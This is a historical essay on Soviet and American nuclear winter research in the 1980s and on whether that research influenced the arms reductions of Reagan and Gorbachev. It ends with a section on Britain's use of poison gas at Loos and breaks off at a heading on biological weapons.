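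According to the CIA, Soviet scientists were the first to test nuclear winter in a three-dimensional model. In 1984 Aleksandrov let the winds carry the smoke, which earlier studies had kept fixed in an even layer. The CIA's analysts considered these advances modest, but they addressed the two faults for which Weinberger's report would later criticise TTAPS, its lack of geography and its motionless smoke.

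The scientists' public claims went much further than their model could support. In April 1984, Aleksandrov said that a nuclear war of any size would end the human race or reduce it to a level below prehistoric life. In August, Moiseyev said that 100 to 150 megatons would be enough to end life on Earth. TTAPS had also found severe cooling after a 100-megaton attack on cities, but the Soviet model did not simulate the effects on people, so it could not show that everyone would die.

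### Golitsyn and the rival institutes

Georgy Golitsyn, of the Academy's Institute of Atmospheric Physics, came to the problem as an expert on Martian dust storms, which warm the air and cool the ground beneath. In May 1983 more than 500 Soviet scientists met in Moscow for a conference against nuclear war, and according to Goure, Golitsyn's paper was the only one specifically about climate. Golitsyn told them that the numerical models needed to estimate the total effect did not yet exist anywhere. He apparently did not know that Aleksandrov was building one elsewhere in Moscow.

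Golitsyn and Alexander Ginzburg then worked out a very simple model with two layers, the atmosphere and the Earth's surface, each with its own temperature. Golitsyn drew the comparison with Mars from his own field, although the TTAPS scientists had made it too. He relied on Crutzen and Birks for the fires, including their high estimate of how much forest would burn.

It is unclear how much Golitsyn already knew of TTAPS. Goure writes that Aleksandrov was the only Soviet scientist at the Cambridge meeting, but the CIA's chronology lists Golitsyn there. Golitsyn wrote that he had learned of the American calculations in the spring of 1982, though Goure suspects he meant 1983.

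Other Soviet scientists disagreed with both the Americans and the Computing Centre. Yuri Izrael, the head of Hydromet, estimated that about 1 percent of the fine particles would reach the stratosphere, compared with 5 percent of the smoke in TTAPS. Kirill Kondrat'ev, a specialist in atmospheric particles, calculated that nitrogen dioxide from the explosions might cool the world by 9.5°C even without any smoke. Western scientists doubted this. In February 1984 his group submitted a separate model of the climate after a nuclear war, published as *Climatic implications of nuclear war according to an one-dimensional model* (Kondrat'ev, Moskalenko and Gusev, 1985).

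Kondrat'ev complained that Aleksandrov and other "like-minded" scientists had drawn conclusions far beyond what their limited work could support. A Hydromet scientist warned that small changes in a model's inputs could greatly change its results. The CIA's analysts saw institutes competing for research money, prestige and seats in the Academy. Goure interpreted the lack of coordination as a sign that senior officials did not take the danger seriously, which is plausible. The lack of coordination also makes it harder to believe that all the Soviet scientists were following the same instructions.

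### What American intelligence concluded

The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Energy Department's intelligence staff jointly wrote the December 1984 assessment. They drew mostly on the international scientific and diplomatic communities, but also used foreign news reports and the debriefing of a recently defected Soviet scientist who knew what the people and institutions involved could do. They took no position on whether nuclear winter would happen.

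They did not expect the research alone to change Soviet nuclear forces, partly because the science was not yet convincing but more importantly because Soviet leaders saw no response to it in American weapons programmes. They therefore expected Soviet leaders to keep relying on large missiles with many warheads and to keep resisting deep cuts in them.

So each government had a reason to wait for the other to act. In his report to Congress three months later, Weinberger declined to assume that Soviet leaders would fear the climate effects. If the analysts were right, those leaders would have seen his decision to leave American policy unchanged as a sign that there was little to fear.

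The analysts also saw a wide gap between what Soviet officials said publicly and what they believed. The public Soviet position was that nuclear winter would be certain and severe, but in private Soviet scientists admitted large uncertainties and errors that made their results too cold. One of them, whose name the CIA blacked out, did not believe the results of his own large computer models because their assumptions were so simple. This is good evidence that the scientists overstated their confidence, but weaker evidence that they thought the danger was imaginary, since a modeller can doubt a predicted cooling of 40 degrees and still expect enough cooling to cause a famine.

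Velikhov said he had personally briefed Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov, and Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff until 1984. The analysts believed Soviet leaders had received such briefings. But this is Velikhov's own account, and it does not include what he told them or how they replied. The analysts guessed that the leaders expected some regions to become colder and darker after a nuclear war but did not expect life to end. They said they did not know the leaders' private views and had seen no significant interest from the Soviet military.

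### The problem for Soviet doctrine

Soviet war plans emphasised massive strikes, launched pre-emptively if an enemy attack seemed imminent. If nuclear winter was real, such a strike would be suicidal even if nearly all the warheads exploded on American soil. The Soviet Union might even suffer more than the United States. Prevailing winds would carry smoke from America and Europe to Soviet territory faster than they would carry Soviet smoke to America, and the analysts thought Soviet farming was more vulnerable than American farming.

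The American strategists Wohlstetter and Weinberger could both answer this problem by recommending smaller, more selective attacks. Soviet strategists were very doubtful that anyone could keep a nuclear war small. Ogarkov wrote in May 1984 that any limited use of nuclear weapons would immediately lead both sides to use everything they had. If he was right, a Soviet planner who believed in nuclear winter could not avoid it by planning a smaller strike, and would have to question whether nuclear weapons were usable at all.

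Soviet politicians had been punished for saying something similar. Georgi Malenkov, then head of the government, warned in March 1954 that a nuclear war would destroy world civilisation. Nikita Khrushchev and his allies forced him to retreat within weeks, and he soon said that it would ruin only capitalism. After Malenkov fell from power in 1955, the party's journal attacked his earlier view. Thirty years later, an official who drew the full strategic conclusion from nuclear winter would have been reviving a discredited position.

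The analysts therefore expected Soviet officials to demand an exceptionally high standard of proof, probably higher than the science could ever meet. They also considered what the Soviet Union might do if its leaders were convinced. Several of these actions would not clearly show that the leaders were convinced, because the government could have taken them for other reasons.

| Possible Soviet change | How it would help | Another reason to do it |
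|---|---|---|
| Store food for about a year | People could survive a lost harvest | Insurance against ordinary bad harvests |
| Build more accurate warheads with lower yields | Each target would burn less | They destroy missile silos more reliably |
| Use non-nuclear warheads in Europe | Smoke from European cities would not drift east | A war might stay conventional |
| Choose targets partly by how well they burn | The same attack would make less smoke | None that is obvious |
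| Defend cities against missiles, as well as military sites | Fewer Soviet cities would burn | It would save their inhabitants |

A change in targeting would have been the clearest sign of Soviet concern about nuclear winter, but foreigners could not have seen it. The analysts suggested watching civil defence food stocks instead. Soviet planners were preparing people to survive for about 30 days, long enough for the worst fallout to decay, and stocks for a year would make sense only if they expected to lose a harvest. Another sign would be a larger role for Hydromet, whose scientists were better qualified to find out what would really happen.

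Oak Ridge's 1988 figure for food reserves does not show whether the Soviet Union had added to its stocks since 1983, or why it kept them.

Under a directive published in July 1984, Soviet civil defence instructors were to inspire firm confidence in the armed forces and in the effectiveness of civil defence, and to ensure that knowledge of modern weapons did not "morally disarm our people". They were not preparing the public for a nuclear winter. In December 1983, Velikhov had told an audience in Washington that protection against nuclear weapons was unrealistic.

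### Goure's charge of propaganda

Goure concluded that the Soviet aim was political. At the Moscow conference in May 1983, Boris Ponomarev, a senior party official, had instructed the scientists to show the grave consequences of nuclear war, expose its "imperialist" causes and strengthen the peace movement. Goure thought nuclear winter suited these purposes perfectly, and that Soviet scientists therefore needed only to repeat the worst Western predictions and appear to have confirmed them.

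He had good evidence that the confirmation was not independent. When he asked Velikhov why Soviet scientists did not provide their own data, Velikhov replied, "we use your data, we just interpret it our way." In November 1983, during a television link between Washington and Moscow, Sagan asked for measurements of particles from Soviet nuclear tests and large fires, and asked which kinds of war Soviet scientists considered likely. After a tense pause, Izrael said the discussions should continue. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Academy's space research institute, proposed sharing data from tests, but the Americans had received nothing by the time of Goure's report in June 1985.

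The physicist Sergei Kapitsa told American senators in December 1983 that nobody could test the theory by experiment, and said that agreement among different research groups was one reason to trust it. Goure answered that groups using the same inputs will naturally agree. He was right about the amount of smoke, which the Soviet scientists had not tried to estimate themselves. But they did use their model to test whether winds and oceans would protect the continents from the effects of that much smoke, and in the model they did not.

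Soviet editors treated foreign and domestic readers differently. At the Moscow conference, the physicist Lev Feoktistov said that American bombs could burn down all the forests in the Soviet Union. Editors kept the remark in the English text, but in the Russian text they reduced it to a statement that the bombs could burn forests over 10 million square kilometres. The Soviet press also avoided the implication that, if a small war could destroy humanity, the Soviet Union had too many warheads as well. Soviet scientists did not publicly support Sagan's call to cut arsenals below the threshold for nuclear winter.

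This evidence shows that the Soviet government used nuclear winter as propaganda, but the scientists may still have been sincere, since a government can exploit a danger that its scientists really fear. Goure allowed that some of them might be personally concerned. Secrecy could explain their silence about Soviet tests and war plans. Goure's sponsor, the Defense Nuclear Agency, had privately described the climate risk as serious in February 1984.

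Americans who worked with the Soviet scientists give a more favourable account. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel led the Federation of American Scientists at the time. His *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013) describes the committee of Soviet scientists that Velikhov chaired, which first wrote to the Americans in 1983 to ask about missile defence. Goure saw the committee as part of the Soviet "peace campaign". Velikhov was also a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, which the Americans did not know in 1983 and 1984. He could therefore have been both a propagandist abroad and a sincere opponent of the arms race at home. Von Hippel was a friend and partner of these men, so he may be too generous, but he saw much more of them than Goure did.

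Russian accounts tend to present the research as a joint discovery. In *About the History and Modeling of Nuclear Winter*, Tarko writes that Soviet and American scientists made their forecasts simultaneously and independently. He worked with Aleksandrov and Moiseyev, so he knew the research well and had a stake in its reputation. The forecasts did appear within the same few months, but they were not independent. Aleksandrov used an American model and American estimates of the smoke, and he had heard the TTAPS results before he began.

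### The KGB and the disappearance of Aleksandrov

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, later claimed that the KGB had invented nuclear winter to turn Western Europeans against NATO's new missiles. The documents from the 1980s contradict him. Crutzen and Birks were working in the West for a Swedish journal, the TTAPS scientists came to the subject from research on asteroids and Martian dust, and scientists at Livermore, a classified weapons laboratory, reached similar results. American intelligence analysts had every reason to report a Soviet invention and had a Soviet defector to ask, but they found that the ideas had travelled from the United States to Moscow.

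The KGB may still have helped to spread the theory. The analysts described a large, well-coordinated campaign aimed at foreign scientists, and by the autumn of 1984 Soviet foreign broadcasts and press releases were mentioning nuclear winter about once a week. The analysts named Velikhov, his committee and other scientific bodies as the organisers. The CIA has withheld the eight-page annex on this network, so we cannot tell from the released text whether intelligence officers belonged to it.

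The KGB probably watched the scientists. After MacCracken gave a brunch for Aleksandrov and some local clergy, a newspaper reported it as a secret talk. Three months later, in Moscow, Aleksandrov introduced him to an "Uncle Yuri" who wanted to hear the story, and MacCracken presumed that he was from the KGB. Such surveillance would not show that the KGB invented Aleksandrov's theory.

On 31 March 1985 Aleksandrov spoke about nuclear winter at a disarmament meeting in Córdoba, Spain. He then left for the Soviet embassy in Madrid and vanished. MacCracken calls the disappearance a cold case. The journalist Andrew Revkin, who investigated it in 1986, thinks Aleksandrov is almost certainly dead.

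People who had been with him in Madrid disagreed about how willingly he went to the embassy. Some Western observers suspected that the KGB had seized him because he was about to disown nuclear winter. Others thought he had defected, and some of his American colleagues kept quiet at first for fear of exposing him. In 1987 the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence accused the CIA of kidnapping him. The accusation could mean the KGB did not know where he was, or that it wanted the CIA to think so. No evidence has confirmed any of these explanations.

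His disappearance does not affect whether the theory is correct. American groups had already reproduced the cooling with better models, and even if he had planned to renounce his own figures, he would have done so because of errors that CIA analysts had already identified.

### What the General Staff knew

The analysts assumed that Soviet planners would want to know how much their own attack and the American reply would cool the Soviet Union. They expected that the Defence Ministry's 12th Chief Directorate, which drew up the requirements for nuclear weapons, and the two main warhead design centres were following the research. But they had found no secret studies and no contact between these organisations and the Computing Centre. Goure, who used only open sources, also did not rule out a secret programme.

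Ogarkov is the only senior officer Velikhov claimed to have briefed whose published views from the period are useful here. In the May 1984 article, he called the continuing build-up of nuclear weapons "senseless" because, he said, each side could already destroy all the other's important targets many times over. The nuclear winter findings might have influenced this view, but an officer could also have reached it from the size of the arsenals alone.

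The American studies therefore don't show whether Soviet planners ever calculated the smoke from their own strikes or changed any targets because of it. After the Cold War, the American analyst John Hines interviewed former General Staff officers and weapons designers about Soviet strategy. Testimony like theirs, and the files of the 12th Chief Directorate, would be much better evidence than anything Velikhov said to foreigners.

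## Did nuclear winter research help bring about arms reductions?

The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) together had about 60,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 8,000 in 2018, according to *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel 2026). Several scientists who worked on nuclear winter believe their research helped start this decline. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985 to 1991, said something similar after leaving office.

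### The case for an effect

Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) make the boldest version of the claim in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*. The group, which includes the TTAPS scientist Toon, writes that the theory "helped to end the nuclear arms race in the 1980s". In their account, Reagan and Gorbachev both accepted the findings, and the arms race was over by 1990. They argue that the collapse of the Soviet Union cannot have ended it, because that came in 1991.

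The claim about the two leaders rests on one remark from each. In February 1985, Reagan compared nuclear war with a volcanic eruption and ended by saying, "It's possible." That is far from giving nuclear winter as a reason for a treaty.

Gorbachev's remark is much stronger. In a September 2000 interview, Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000), he said that Russian and American models had shown that a nuclear winter would be extremely destructive to all life on Earth, and that "the knowledge of that was a great stimulus to us" to act. He was looking back about 15 years, and he had a reason to pick an example that connected weapons with nature. He was in New York partly to preside over the State of the World Forum, which he had founded to discuss global problems such as poverty and the environment, and the interviewer had asked whether the nuclear danger had grown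 or shrunk and whether the environment now needed equally daring steps. Still, he made the decisions himself, and nobody had prompted him to mention nuclear winter.

He had also mentioned it in August 1994, when the Russian scientist Yuri Smirnov asked him how it had felt to receive control of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. According to the historian Vladislav Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, he replied that one-thousandth of the accumulated weapons could destroy all living things, and added, "I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'" If he remembered correctly, he knew of the research by March 1985, before he made any disarmament proposals, but that does not show that the research led to them. One-thousandth of the two arsenals would have been about 60 warheads, and even the smallest attack that TTAPS found alarming used 1,000. Gorbachev seems to have absorbed the exaggerated version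 of the theory that Soviet scientists were giving to the public.

Von Hippel, who worked with Gorbachev's scientific advisers, told Retro Report, a documentary producer, that Gorbachev "certainly has testified" that nuclear winter increased his concern about the arms race. Von Hippel's opinion is informed, but here he is reporting what Gorbachev said and adds no observation of his own. In his 2026 history of the cuts, he credits Gorbachev, Reagan and public protest, and does not mention nuclear winter.

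### What the two countries cut

The reductions came through two treaties that Gorbachev signed, two unilateral decisions in 1991, and further treaties between the United States and Russia. Strategic warheads are those on long-range missiles and bombers that can reach the other country's homeland.

| Date | Agreement or decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, about 2,700 in all |
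| July 1991 | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) | Limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads by 2001; in 1985 the United States had about 12,000 and the Soviet Union about 10,000 |
| Autumn 1991 | Unilateral cuts by Presidents Bush and Gorbachev | The United States withdrew over 3,000 short-range weapons from allied countries; Gorbachev took nuclear weapons away from the Soviet ground forces |
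| 2018 | Deadline for the limits in New START, a treaty of 2010 | Left each side with about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads |

START I's limit of 6,000 warheads applied to "accountable" warheads, and its counting rules credited many bombers with fewer weapons than they could carry. The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy missiles but let them keep the warheads. The Soviet Union never published its totals, so every figure for the combined stockpile is partly an estimate. Some estimates put the world total in 1986 nearer 70,000.

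The dates also complicate Robock and colleagues' argument from timing. They say that in 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev "took the first steps in history" to reduce the number of nuclear weapons. But the American stockpile had already shrunk by about 30 percent in the two decades before Weinberger's 1985 report, and the combined American and Soviet total kept rising for more than two years after TTAPS appeared.

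The Soviet collapse did not end the build-up, because the combined total peaked five years earlier, but it had a lot to do with the size of the cuts. Von Hippel attributes the start of the steep fall in the American stockpile in the early 1990s mainly to the unilateral decisions of 1991 to withdraw weapons. Bush began those withdrawals because the Soviet Union was breaking up and he feared that nobody would reliably control its warheads, which is a different danger from the smoke that causes nuclear winter.

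### Proposals older than the research

The main American proposals came before anyone had calculated a nuclear winter. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types. This "zero option" became the core of the INF Treaty six years later, although the negotiators extended it to the whole world and to shorter-range missiles. In May 1982 he called for equal ceilings on strategic warheads at least a third below existing levels. The United States proposed a limit at that time of 5,000 ballistic missile warheads a side, and START I eventually allowed 4,900.

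The zero option may have been an insincere proposal. In the Boston Review, the historian Lawrence Wittner quotes Thomas Graham, a senior official at the American arms control agency, as saying that the administration had offered it to make sure the negotiations failed and the deployments went ahead. Other officials denied this. Richard Perle, who wrote the proposal, recalled that Weinberger had been reluctant to back it because he "was afraid the Soviets would accept it".

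Nuclear winter research therefore cannot explain where the American terms came from, but it might explain why Gorbachev accepted them. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived in Europe. By 1987 Gorbachev was willing to give up many more missiles than the United States would. If the research had an important effect on the treaties, it was probably through its influence on him.

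Even in Moscow, some of the groundwork for arms reductions predated nuclear winter research. Zubok writes that when Gorbachev took power, nobody in the Politburo, the committee that ran the country, opposed arms talks. Its members had agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war. The Soviet side was therefore repeating its established view when Gorbachev and Reagan jointly declared in November 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", though one American adviser thought the statement a major reversal.

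Gorbachev's January 1986 plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000 also came from an unexpected source. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, and Georgy Kornienko, a deputy foreign minister, worked it out separately from the other arms control officials and persuaded Gorbachev to adopt it. Both men supported disarmament partly because they thought the United States needed nuclear weapons for its aims around the world and the Soviet Union did not, a reason that didn't depend on believing in nuclear winter.

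### What Gorbachev told his colleagues

Notes from the time are better evidence of Gorbachev's motives than interviews he gave in retirement. Anatoly Chernyaev, his foreign policy assistant, took notes at Politburo meetings and later gave them to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. *The Reykjavik File*, from the same archive, brings together Soviet and American records of Gorbachev and Reagan's October 1986 summit in Iceland.

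In March 1986, according to Zubok, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Americans were counting on Soviet fear of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme, to "exhaust" the Soviet Union. While preparing for Reykjavik, he warned that a new round of the arms race would be beyond Soviet means, "because we are at the limit of our capabilities". *Notes from the Politburo Session*, Chernyaev's record of a planning meeting that September, opens with the American conditions for the summit, which concerned an arrested American journalist and a list of Soviet dissidents. In February 1987 Gorbachev proposed to settle the intermediate-range missiles separately from missile defence, and called this "our response to the state of public opinion around the world".

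None of the Politburo remarks that Zubok and Wittner quote mentions smoke or the climate. This is only moderate evidence against the claim that nuclear winter research helped bring about arms reductions, because historians choose quotations that bear on their own arguments, and Politburo members who already agreed about the danger may have seen no need to discuss it. A single passage in which Gorbachev used nuclear winter to defend a particular concession would considerably strengthen the claim.

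Of the Gorbachev remarks that Zubok quotes, the closest to a mention of nuclear winter is one he made to former American president Richard Nixon in Moscow in the summer of 1986. Gorbachev argued that a country gained nothing by arming itself against a weaker one, because the weaker side might "simply detonate all its nuclear devices, even on its own territory", which would be suicide for that side and "a slow killing for the adversary". He was describing shared harm, and his example works almost exactly like a doomsday machine. But he spoke a few months after the Chernobyl accident spread radioactive dust across Europe, so he was more likely thinking of fallout than of soot.

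Gorbachev's conduct at Reykjavik also fits other motives better than fear of nuclear winter. He and Reagan came close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons within ten years. Gorbachev demanded in return that the United States give up plans to test missile defences in space, Reagan refused, and they left without a treaty. A leader concerned above all with the number of warheads that might burn cities would have had good reason to accept both the cuts and the tests. Gorbachev may reasonably have feared that missile defences would make an American first strike more likely, but that is a concern about the traditional strategic balance.

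### The scientists as advisers

The research could also have affected policy through the people who carried it out. Velikhov, who sponsored the Soviet work on nuclear winter, was one of Gorbachev's close advisers, and Roald Sagdeev became another. In December 1983, at Senator Ted Kennedy's invitation, Velikhov and three colleagues testified about nuclear winter at a forum in the US Senate (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Such meetings helped the Soviet scientists get to know Americans who wanted the same treaties.

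The advice that Velikhov and Sagdeev are known to have given Gorbachev was mostly about subjects other than nuclear winter. They told him that the Soviet Union could defeat American missile defences with decoys and other countermeasures, far more cheaply than by copying them. Soviet designers estimated that such measures would cost about a tenth as much as the American programme. This mattered a great deal because Gorbachev could hardly drop his demand for limits on missile defence while he thought it might work. In early 1987, another adviser, Alexander Yakovlev, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, both urged him to drop the demand. The INF Treaty followed within the year.

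Velikhov also arranged for an American environmental group to set up earthquake sensors near the Soviet nuclear test site in July 1986, to show that foreigners could check whether the Soviet Union was testing. Gorbachev had second thoughts after a hostile Politburo meeting, but Velikhov told him the group was already there.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that foreign scientists and activists influenced Soviet policy in this way, and credits them with the original idea for Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests. *Unarmed Forces*, a review of his book in Physics Today, calls the argument powerful but warns that anyone who makes it can expect to be accused of revisionism by people who think the Soviet Union simply ran out of money. Evangelista's case for the scientists is persuasive, but it does not depend on nuclear winter, because the Soviet committee first wrote to the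 Americans in 1983 about missile defence.

### Limits far above the threshold

Sagan had put the climatic threshold very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. START I allowed the two countries 12,000 accountable warheads in total, six times the top of his range and more than the 10,400 that exploded in the TTAPS base case. The treaty did not cover short-range weapons or warheads in storage. Even New START left the two countries well above 2,000, with about 3,400 deployed warheads between them.

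The treaties set limits on warheads, launchers and missile ranges. They did not address how many cities or refineries a country planned to hit, although the amount of smoke depends heavily on this, and they did not limit how much of its arsenal a country could use in one war.

Negotiators often settle for less than they want, so a high limit does not prove that neither leader feared nuclear winter. Gorbachev's public goal was zero, which would satisfy any threshold. But even if the leaders did fear nuclear winter, the climate research did not supply the limit of 6,000 for each side. That limit was roughly half of what each had in 1985, and Gorbachev had offered to cut by half as a first stage in January 1986. People choose figures like this because both sides can see that they are fair.

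### Other reasons for the cuts

Soviet economic strain is the most familiar explanation. Gorbachev told Der Spiegel (2015) that the burden of the arms race "did indeed play a role", and his warnings before Reykjavik support this claim. But the timing fits poorly. In October 1986 he assured the Politburo that military spending would not fall, and Zubok finds serious pressure on the budget only by the end of 1988, a year after the INF Treaty. Economic strain gave Gorbachev a good reason to avoid a new round of the arms race, but it explains less well why he destroyed missiles the country had already paid for.

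Zubok gives more weight to Gorbachev's wider programme of Soviet reform. The reformers around Gorbachev believed that decades of trying to match American weapons had blocked every attempt to raise living standards. He also came to believe that security was something countries had to share. These motives help explain cuts to conventional forces, which fear of nuclear winter does not, such as his December 1988 announcement that he would withdraw 5,000 tanks and 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe.

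Gorbachev himself often stressed Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. On the twentieth anniversary he wrote that it "opened my eyes like nothing else" (quoted in The Cipher Brief), and that, according to experts, a single large Soviet missile could contain a hundred Chernobyls. *Turning Point at Chernobyl* (Gorbachev, 2006), published the same month, suggested that the accident was perhaps the main cause of the Soviet collapse. It did not give him the idea of abolishing nuclear weapons, which he had proposed three months earlier. But Zubok thinks that it made disarmament a moral duty for Soviet leaders, and that Gorbachev decided immediately afterwards to seek a breakthrough. Unlike nuclear winter, which was a calculation, Chernobyl had forced the government to mobilise troops and resettle whole communities.

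Gorbachev's explanation in these later statements also varied with the occasion. He emphasised nuclear winter in an interview about the environment, Chernobyl on its anniversary, and economic strain when a journalist asked about it. All three may have influenced him, but no single statement reliably shows how much each mattered.

Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons also predated the research. In April 1982 he told radio listeners that nobody could win a nuclear war and that no country should ever start one, and in March 1983 he called on scientists to make nuclear weapons obsolete. At Reykjavik, without consulting the Pentagon or his allies, he proposed eliminating them. A different president might not have welcomed Gorbachev's offers to reduce arms.

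The peace movement had put pressure on Reagan from the beginning. Robert McFarlane, who became his national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House had treated the nuclear freeze campaign as a serious political threat. From the spring of 1982 until about late spring 1983, he organised officials from every relevant agency to argue against it around the country. Sagan did not announce the nuclear winter findings until that October, so they did not create this pressure, though they may have added to it later. Sagan warned tens of millions of American viewers about nuclear winter in November 1983, and Reagan's strategists considered public fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability" in the 1984 election. But none of the officials Wittner quotes mentions nuclear winter.

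Supporters of the American build-up credit it with bringing about the arms reductions. "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked," President Bush claimed in 1992. They have a point about the INF Treaty, because the new American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Soviet leaders badly wanted them gone. But the build-up does not explain why Gorbachev accepted a trade his predecessors had refused, and he and several colleagues denied that American power had intimidated them. Von Hippel thinks missile defence delayed the agreements. Levine (2015), in *Arms reduction and alternate Cold War histories*, questions how confident anyone can be about what would have happened under different circumstances, and the same doubt applies to claims about what would have happened without nuclear winter research.

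We can't test what would have happened without TTAPS, but the reductions would probably have taken much the same form, because each of the main cuts can be adequately explained without nuclear winter. The INF Treaty can be explained by an existing American offer, the Soviet wish to remove the American missiles, and Gorbachev's decision to stop insisting on equal cuts. START I can be explained by Gorbachev's reforms and a negotiation that had begun in 1982. The cuts of 1991 came as the nuclear-armed Soviet Union was falling apart, which is enough to explain them.

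### The historians' verdicts

Historians give nuclear winter research less credit for arms reductions than the climate scientists do. Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest history of the research, concluded that nuclear winter was plausible but did little to shape policy. In a summary of his book that Zeringue (2009) published, he wrote that the Reagan administration came to accept the effect as real and then "co-opted" it by claiming that its arms programmes would prevent nuclear war and therefore nuclear winter. Weinberger's report supports this account, since in it he used the new danger to justify programmes that his department was already running. Badash mainly studied American science and politics, so his conclusion is more reliable for American policy than for Soviet policy.

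Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, looked at both countries and found more influence. Knoblauch (2014), who reviewed the article, reports that Rubinson thought Congress had largely ignored nuclear winter while some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, had listened. He includes it among many causes of the end of the Cold War, alongside human rights, democracy and mutual assured destruction.

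Rubinson's most original evidence concerns Soviet dissidents. Vladimir Brodsky and an independent peace organisation, the Moscow Trust Group, tried to tell ordinary Soviet citizens about nuclear winter, which the authorities preferred to discuss with foreigners. The state put Brodsky on trial for "aggravated hooliganism". The case shows that the theory could embarrass the Soviet government, but not that it changed Soviet arms policy. On the most important question, Gorbachev's own motives, Rubinson cites the same Salon interview as Robock and colleagues, so the two works are not independent sources.

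Wittner argues that public resistance to nuclear weapons forced Reagan's officials to negotiate seriously, drawing on interviews with many of them and on their memoirs and archives. He shows convincingly that they worried about protest, Congress and nervous allies, but he doesn't include nuclear winter in his explanation. Zubok puts Gorbachev's reforms first and mentions nuclear winter only through the 1994 interview.

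### How large was the effect?

The evidence does not show that the cuts would have been much smaller or later without the research. No known document connects it to a decision to reduce arms, and the agreed limits were not based on it.

Nuclear winter research more plausibly supported leaders who already wanted reductions. Gorbachev twice said that he had known about it, and he had advisers who could explain it. It would have strengthened his view that matching every American weapon was pointless, because a large enough attack would ruin the attacker whether or not the two sides had equal arsenals. His colleagues had long agreed that nobody could win a nuclear war, so the research probably did more to confirm existing beliefs than to change them.

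The best-documented effect came decades later, when campaigners used the research in public arguments. At three international conferences in 2013 and 2014, scientists told diplomats from over 100 countries that a distant nuclear war could destroy their harvests, which many of the diplomats had not heard before. Robock also spoke at the United Nations in June 2017, while governments were negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The following month, 122 countries voted to adopt the treaty. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined it, so the research seems to have persuaded governments without nuclear weapons much more readily than those with them.

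Fear of the climate effects should have outlasted the friendship between Washington and Moscow, because those effects don't depend on diplomacy, but the treaties did not last. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of testing a forbidden missile, and Russia followed. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The stockpiles are still far smaller than in 1986, partly because accurate conventional weapons have replaced nuclear ones in some roles. But in 2023 a commission created by Congress recommended that the United States prepare to put stored warheads back on its missiles. Von Hippel estimates that the United States could double its deployed force fairly quickly. That would give it about 3,400 deployed warheads, as many as New START had left the two countries combined.

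## Have armed forces changed their minds about other weapons that harmed their own side?

No army has lived through a nuclear winter, so the history of the 1980s shows only how officials reacted to calculations of its effects. Poison gas and cluster munitions injured the forces that used them, and biological weapons seemed likely to. Their histories show whether armed forces then redesigned these weapons, restricted their use, relied on them less or renounced them.

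### Gas at Loos

The British army first used poison gas on 25 September 1915, near the French town of Loos. According to the National Army Museum, Britain had condemned Germany for using gas earlier in the war, but wanted a new way to break through. Engineers were to release chlorine from cylinders in the front trenches and let the wind carry it to the Germans. At about five that morning General Haig, who commanded the attack, had an aide light a cigarette to check the wind. The smoke drifted gently towards the Germans, and Haig let the attack go ahead.

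In some places the wind then failed or turned. History of War's *Battle of Loos, 25 September-14 October 1915* reports that much of the gas lingered between the lines or drifted back over the British. *The Battle of Loos, 1915* gives the amount of gas as 140 tons, in 5,100 cylinders, and counts 2,632 British gas casualties, only seven of whom died.

This was private harm, and everyone from the men in the trenches to Haig knew about it within hours. But it was a small part of the battle, in which the British suffered more than 60,000 casualties, according to War History Online's *When the British 1st Used Poison Gas*. The first assault also broke through the German front line despite the gas. A commander could reasonably conclude that gas was worth having if he could get it to the enemy.

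The British used gas again on 13 October, less than three weeks later. Over the next two years they issued much better masks and found ways to release the gas farther from their own men. The Livens projector, a simple mortar dug into the ground, threw drums of gas into the German trenches, and artillery shells carried gas farther still. These methods made the British much less dependent on the wind. All the armies together used roughly 124,000 tons of gas during the war, nearly 900 times the amount used at Loos.

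After 1918, fear of retaliation did more to stop armies from using gas than fear that their own gas would harm them. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a secret review for the National Security Council, lists three later users of lethal gas: Italy in Abyssinia, Japan in China, and Egypt against royalists in Yemen. None of their victims could retaliate with gas. The review also predicts that the Soviet Union would not start using gas in a conventional war against an opponent that could retaliate with it, although most American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had at least 175,000 tons.

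In 1969 the United States had about 30,000 tons of mustard gas and nerve agents, and it was working on another redesign to protect its own side, the "binary" shell. This shell holds two relatively harmless chemicals that mix only after firing, so an accident in a depot or on a train would not release nerve agent. Production began in the late 1980s, more than 70 years after Loos.

### Biological weapons in 1969

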